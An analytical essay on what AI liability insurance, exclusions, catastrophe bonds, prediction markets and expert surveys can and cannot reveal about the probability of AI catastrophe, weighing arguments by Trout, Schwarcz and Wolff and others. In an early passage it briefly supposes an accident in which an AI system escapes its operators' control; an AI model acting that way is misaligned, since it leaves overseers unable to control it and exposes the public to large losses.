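Bankruptcy also caps an insurer's losses. Suppose an insurer has $10 billion of capital and has sold $50 billion of cover that would all fall due after a single model failure, which has a 0.1% chance of happening each year. Customers' expected claims are $50 million a year, but the insurer can pay only $10 billion, so its shareholders' expected loss is only about $10 million a year. If competition pushed the total premium down to $10 million, an outsider who divided it by the $50 billion of cover would infer a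 0.02% chance of failure, a fifth of the insurer's own estimate. Regulators and wary customers limit this underpricing, but a rule that insurers must survive a 1-in-200-year loss does not by itself require them to hold any capital for a 1-in-1,000-year loss.

If humans went extinct, nobody would be left to make or pay claims. An insurer that saw a 1% chance of extinction this year would therefore have no reason to raise any premium, and could even cut its fire premiums slightly because extinction would prevent some claims. Trout and colleagues accept that no institution can insure extinction, but suggest that covering lesser disasters with related causes may help control that risk. The price of cover for, say, a $500 million accident involving an AI system that escaped its operators' control might also be indirect evidence about worse outcomes. But to estimate the risk of extinction from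 that price, a reader would need to know how often such accidents lead to extinction, which is much of what people disagree about.

### Where private cover runs out

Insurers and AI researchers often mean different things by "catastrophe." According to Trout and colleagues, a catastrophic risk in insurance is a rare loss of roughly hundreds of millions of dollars or more. Many people in AI policy use the phrase for disasters such as widespread bioterrorism or the collapse of critical infrastructure, which Trout and colleagues call societal-scale risks. An insurer that quotes for "catastrophic AI risk" may therefore have a $300 million lawsuit in mind.

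Trout and colleagues think losses in the low tens of billions of dollars would strain private insurers but not exceed what they could bear. This is plausible, since insurers survived the $32.5 billion they lost in the attacks of September 11, 2001, although many then stopped covering terrorism. Trout and colleagues use $50 billion as a rule of thumb for where societal-scale losses begin, though elsewhere they put such losses at hundreds of billions or more. They expect governments to provide most of the cover above the $50 billion threshold. The economists Cutler and Summers put the cost of COVID-19 to the United States alone at $16 trillion, or 320 times that threshold.

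The $50 billion threshold depends on how much capital insurers have, not on how likely a loss is. Private insurers might cover a $20 billion loss with a 1-in-100 chance each year, but refuse to cover a $500 billion loss with a 1-in-a-million chance. OpenAI reportedly has $300 million of cover, which is 0.6% of the threshold. Trout and colleagues believe that businesses could buy billions of dollars of AI cover by 2030. Even then, a lack of private cover above the threshold would not show that insurers expected losses of that size.

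### Crude premiums

Below the threshold, insurers might still price coverage for AI developers well enough to be useful. Schwarcz and Wolff (2025), in *Why Liability and Insurance Won't Save AI*, doubt this because of what happened in cyber insurance. In 2012 the US Department of Homeland Security gathered experts to discuss how to expand that market, in the hope that insurers would learn from claims which precautions worked and reward customers who took them. Instead, most insurers relied on questionnaires and set prices by revenue and industry. A customer could truthfully report that it encrypted its data even if it did so badly.

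Schwarcz and Wolff (2025), in *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance*, add two commercial obstacles. Brokers and customers press insurers to keep their checks light, and an insurer that asks for more may lose the business. After an incident, the lawyers insurers supply sometimes prefer to leave no record of which safeguards were in place, because a plaintiff could use it in court, and without that record insurers can't learn from their own claims. Schwarcz and Wolff expect these problems to be worse for AI, where even developers disagree about which safeguards work.

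Suppose two AI developers have the same revenue and each want $100 million of cover. One has a 0.2% chance of using up its cover in a year and the other has a 1.8% chance. An insurer that looks only at revenue charges each of them $1 million before expenses. The insurer breaks even on average, but the first developer pays five times its expected loss and the second pays just over half of its expected loss. An outsider could infer the average risk from these prices, but not which developer is riskier.

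The rate filings suggest that cyber prices were slightly less crude than this, because many were adjusted for a customer's answers about security. But those answers came from the kind of questionnaire that Schwarcz and Wolff distrust.

Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, concedes that insurers will struggle to price the risk of individual developers, but argues that crude premiums can still help. If a premium depends on the scale of a company's operations, it rises as the company deploys its models more widely. The company then pays now for some of the catastrophic costs to which it would otherwise give too little weight, because of competition, overconfidence or the knowledge that it could never pay for them all. Insurers can also refuse to cover developers that lack certain protections, as cyber insurers do with customers that lack multi-factor authentication.

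Trout (2026), in *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance*, adds that AI is in one respect easier to assess than nuclear power once was, because testers can cheaply attack a live AI system to see how it fails, which nobody can do with a reactor. Cyber insurers have also begun to scan customers' systems continuously instead of relying on an annual questionnaire. Trout now works for AIUC but did the research before joining and without the company's funding.

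### How well insurers price rare disasters

Trout argues that insurers price catastrophic risks fairly well once they know they are covering them. The evidence is mostly loss ratios, which are claims as a percentage of premiums. Insurers usually aim for 40% to 60%. In 2017 the WannaCry and NotPetya cyberattacks cost insurers about $3 billion, yet American cyber insurers had a loss ratio of only 32.4%.

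That ratio is weaker evidence than it looks. Property insurers that had never charged for hacking bore much of the cost of NotPetya. The drug company Merck alone claimed $1.4 billion under its property policies. By Trout's own standard, a ratio below 40% also suggests that insurers are overcharging. And insurers can learn little about a rare disaster from a few good years. If a catastrophe that would cost 20 years' premiums has a 1% chance of happening each year, it adds 20 percentage points to the true long-run loss ratio. But there is about a 90% chance that ten years will pass without one, and the recorded ratio for those years would then leave it out.

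Cyber insurers' losses jumped in 2020 and 2021. Trout blames the pandemic, which sent employees home to work on poorly protected computers, and so counts the episode as a failure to foresee COVID-19. Schwarcz and Wolff count it as a failure to foresee ransomware. They date the surge in claims to 2019 and 2020, and if it began in 2019, the pandemic can't have started it.

According to Trout, insurers do badly only with dangers they have not thought of, such as the attacks of September 2001. Life insurers, who plan for epidemics, came through COVID-19 fairly well, while business interruption insurers lost heavily because they had not foreseen long lockdowns. This distinction is harder to draw in advance. The insurer that sold Chicago's airports terrorism cover had thought of terrorism, but apparently not of an attack on the scale of September 2001. An AI insurer could similarly prepare for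 one kind of model failure and face another.

Trout's strongest example is nuclear power. A study of premiums from 1981 implied that insurers expected serious damage to a reactor core once in 400 reactor-years, while the government's figure was once in 20,000. The actual accident rate was closer to the insurers' estimate. This agrees with the evidence from Three Mile Island, but those insurers could inspect the reactors, and neither comparison tests their view of losses above the coverage limits they sold.

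### A useful premium can be a bad forecast

A premium can improve a developer's behaviour without being accurate. Suppose deploying a model more widely would earn a developer $30 million but cause $50 million of expected harm, which the developer ignores. If wider deployment adds $40 million to its premium, the developer holds back, even though the charge is 20% too low. A charge of $200 million, four times the expected harm, would have the same effect.

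An accurate premium can also fail to improve behaviour. Suppose an insurer sets premiums by revenue alone and charges a developer $1 million for $100 million of cover, and the developer has a 1% chance of using it all up. Tests costing $300,000 would halve that chance and reduce expected claims by $500,000. But the premium would stay the same because revenue would not change, so the insurer would keep the saving and the developer has no reason to pay for the tests. Schwarcz and Wolff's objection is mainly about this missing reward, while Trout's reply is mainly about how widely developers deploy their models. Both could be right even if the premium is a poor forecast.

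A liability premium also depends on what courts will make a company pay. Weil and Arnold (2025), in comments to a California working group on AI, argued that insurance will probably not make companies bear the costs they cause unless the law holds them liable. Trout notes that a company can reduce its liability by destroying evidence of its negligence, without making anyone safer. Premiums could therefore fall because AI has become less dangerous or because its developers have become better at avoiding liability.

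Insurance may even increase the use of AI. In *Insurance as AI Risk Infrastructure*, Yuan, Wei and colleagues (2026) simulated 300 businesses, using a language model to make their decisions. By the end, 84% had adopted AI when they could buy insurance, and 75% when they could not. The simulation covered businesses that use AI, whereas Trout is mainly concerned with developers. It also held moral hazard constant, so it can't show whether insured businesses would take less care.

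### What to conclude from an AI exclusion

An exclusion is some evidence that small, frequent losses are coming, because insurers see claims and complaints that the public does not. Suppose insurers that expect many AI claims file for an exclusion 90% of the time, and those that expect few file 60% of the time. A reader who put the chance of many claims at 40% should raise it to 50% after one independent filing. Sixty insurers filing much the same standard form should count as much weaker evidence than sixty separate judgments.

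When an insurer excludes a failure that would hit thousands of businesses at once, it shows that it can't rule out a loss too large to bear. That might surprise readers who don't know how few companies supply foundation models, but others learn very little from it, because an insurer can exclude such a failure without judging how likely it is.

An insurer's decision to exclude a mass catastrophe is almost no evidence that the catastrophe is likely, because the size of the possible loss is reason enough to exclude it. Suppose an insurer has sold 10,000 general liability policies, each with a $1 million limit. A disaster with a 1-in-10,000 annual chance adds at most $100 a year to the expected loss on each policy, but the insurer could owe $10 billion at once. An insurer that thought about this disaster would want to exclude it at 1 in 10,000, and probably at 1 in a million too.

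Trout and colleagues advise insurers to exclude catastrophic AI risks that their policies now cover without mentioning, partly to alert everyone else to prepare. If insurers follow this advice, exclusions will become more common even without new evidence that a catastrophe is likely. Similarly, an insurer dropping its exclusion to win customers is no reason to feel safer about catastrophe.

### Insurers and other forecasters

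People who want a probability of AI catastrophe can also consult trained forecasters, surveys of researchers, and prediction markets, where traders buy and sell contracts that pay out if an event happens.

| Forecaster | What they lose if wrong | What they know | How independent they are | How anyone can score them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insurers | Their capital, up to the policy limit | Claims and customers; less about the newest models | Often share wording and follow leaders | By claims, if losses are frequent; refusals go unscored |
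| Surveyed AI researchers | Usually nothing | How AI systems work; less about rare disasters | Answer separately but read the same research | By outcomes, though the biggest questions take decades |
| Trained forecasters | Reputation and small prizes | Past frequencies and how to weigh evidence | Often see each other's arguments | By outcomes on short-range questions |
| Prediction markets | Traders' own money | Whatever any trader knows | Everyone sees the price, but dissenters can profit | By outcomes, if traders survive to collect |

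Researchers and trained forecasters have estimated the probability of an AI catastrophe, which insurance premiums leave out, but their estimates differ widely. Friedman (2025) cites a 2023 survey of more than 2,500 AI experts, whose median estimate was a 5% chance that AI causes an extinction-level event. A reader's comment on *Apocalypse insurance and the hardline libertarian take on AI* quotes an estimate of 0.38% by 2100 from superforecasters, people with unusually good forecasting records. The survey question set no deadline, which may explain a little of the thirteenfold difference.

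Past forecasts of AI progress give some reason to distrust the lower figure. In a tournament that the Forecasting Research Institute held in 2022, superforecasters gave a 2.3% chance that an AI system would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and subject experts gave 8.6%. AI systems did so in July 2025. Across four such questions about AI, superforecasters gave an average probability of 9.7% to what happened, and the experts gave 24.6%.

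However, people who underestimate how fast AI improves don't necessarily underestimate how dangerous it is. The institute's 2025 review found that participants who did better on short-range questions did not hold noticeably different views about extinction, so the scores can't show which group is right about catastrophe. Insurers have no comparable record, because a premium rarely comes with a stated probability to score.

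Prediction markets price remote dangers badly. Suppose a contract that pays $1 if an AI catastrophe happens within ten years trades at 5 cents. A trader who is sure it won't happen can bet against it by tying up 95 cents for ten years to earn 5 cents, or about 0.5% a year. A savings account pays more, so the price could stay too high. A contract on extinction would instead be priced too low, because even someone who thought extinction likely would have no reason to buy a contract whose payout would be worthless.

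### Quotes, bonds and mandatory cover

As with the cyber filings, we could learn more from quotes at several limits than from a single premium. Trout estimates from conversations with insurers that a few of them might sell frontier developers a few hundred million dollars of catastrophe cover for 6% to 10% of the limit a year. Typical cyber premiums are 0.05% to 0.5% of the limit. Without loads, a price of 6% to 10% would imply that a developer had a 1-in-17 to 1-in-10 chance of using up the whole policy each year. But the cost of capital alone could explain the price, as it could for Chicago's airports.

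Comparing slices of cover helps with that problem. Suppose an insurer charges 8% for the first $100 million of cover and 7% for the second, and the cost of capital accounts for 6 percentage points of each price. The remaining 2% and 1% suggest that the insurer thinks a loss is half as likely to use up the second slice as the first. Someone who ignored the cost of capital would think the two were almost equally likely. Trout expects insurers to sell little cover beyond $500 million, so even with a full set of quotes, we could only extrapolate to larger losses.

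Catastrophe bonds could raise money from investors outside the insurance industry. *AI Governance through Markets* (2025) suggests that a large AI incident might create a market for them, and AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* proposes that developers sponsor the bonds. Investors put up the money at the start, so the price would not depend on whether an insurer could pay. If investors could trade the bonds, the price would also change as their views of the risk changed.

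That price would have new problems as a forecast. Trout and colleagues report that the leading AI-related companies account for about three quarters of the S&P 500's returns since ChatGPT's launch. Unlike a hurricane, an AI disaster could therefore hit investors' shares and bonds together, and they would want extra compensation for that risk. Investors would also know far less about the developer's models than the developer does. And since they can lose only what they put in, the price would not reflect any damage beyond that amount, just as a premium does not reflect damage beyond the policy limit.

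A law could require developers to buy cover. Trout argues against a broad requirement with limits of about $100 million, because insurers would compete for customers and wait for claims data. Trout would rather require only a few leading developers to buy at least $2 billion of cover for named catastrophic risks, from a highly rated insurer that no developer owns by itself. The developers could form a jointly owned mutual, or the government could make insurers pool the risk. With that much at stake, the insurer would have to study how disasters might happen before any occurred. AI Frontiers' *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* also favours mandatory insurance, because certifiers that developers choose and pay have a reason to be lenient.

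This might produce the best-informed premium of any private arrangement, but the premium would reflect only one institution's opinion. With a single insurer, no competitor could undercut its price or publicly disagree with it, and if it were a mutual, the companies whose risk it judged would own it. The required $2 billion is only 4% of the $50 billion threshold. Friedman would make AI companies collectively liable for catastrophic damages so that they monitor one another. They would then have a reason to consider damages above $2 billion, but only up to the value of their combined assets.

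### Pooled claims and surveyed experts

Insurers could learn faster if they pooled their claims and near misses. Trout and colleagues cite the Closed Claims Project, which used insurers' records of malpractice claims to make anaesthesia safer and helped lower premiums. They also suggest that governments share summary results from classified tests of AI models, which no private evaluator could supply. Schwarcz and Wolff want the law to require companies to report AI incidents, because companies otherwise have good reasons to hide them.

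Pooling insurers' data would most improve estimates of common losses. Ten thousand businesses that each use AI for a year provide 10,000 observations of how often a chatbot defames someone, but only one observation of a disaster that would strike them all at once. Ten years without such a disaster would rule out only annual probabilities above about 26%, at 95% confidence. Pooling would also make insurers' prices less independent, because an error in the shared database would affect them all.

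Trout's 2024 proposal gets around the policy limit by having the government charge for the whole expected harm. Developers of the largest models would pay a fee for each training run, and the government would cover disasters that private insurers can't. An agency would estimate how much harm each kind of disaster would do, and a survey of experts, including the developers, would supply the probabilities. If a training run had a 0.01% chance of causing $10 trillion of damage, the fee would be $1 billion. In the example that opened this section, the same threat added $10,000 to the premium.

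Experts might answer carelessly, and developers would want to understate the risk. Trout would therefore pay respondents by a method called the Bayesian Truth Serum, which rewards answers that turn out to be more common than people predicted. Each person gives an answer and estimates how many others will give it. The main part of the reward is:

score = logarithm of (actual share giving the answer ÷ share that respondents predicted)

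Suppose 40% of experts say that a disaster's probability is above 1%, but respondents had predicted that only 25% would. Those experts each score about 0.47. The other 60% each score about −0.22, because respondents had predicted 75%. People tend to take their own opinion as a sign of what others think, so someone who answers honestly can expect their answer to be more common than others predict. In theory, honest answers then score best on average, as long as enough other respondents are honest too. Because developers have a conflict of interest, the agency could leave out a developer's own answers when setting that developer's fee.

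The method rewards experts for honest answers but never checks those answers against what happens. If most experts share a mistake, they can still be rewarded for reporting it sincerely. Trout acknowledges that a government could not pay anyone after extinction. It could still collect the fee beforehand. The comment that quotes the superforecasters' 0.38% values the world at 20 years of its output. With output at $100 trillion a year, that probability would justify a total charge of $7.6 trillion and the surveyed researchers' 5% would justify $100 trillion, so the charge would depend mostly on whom the agency asked.
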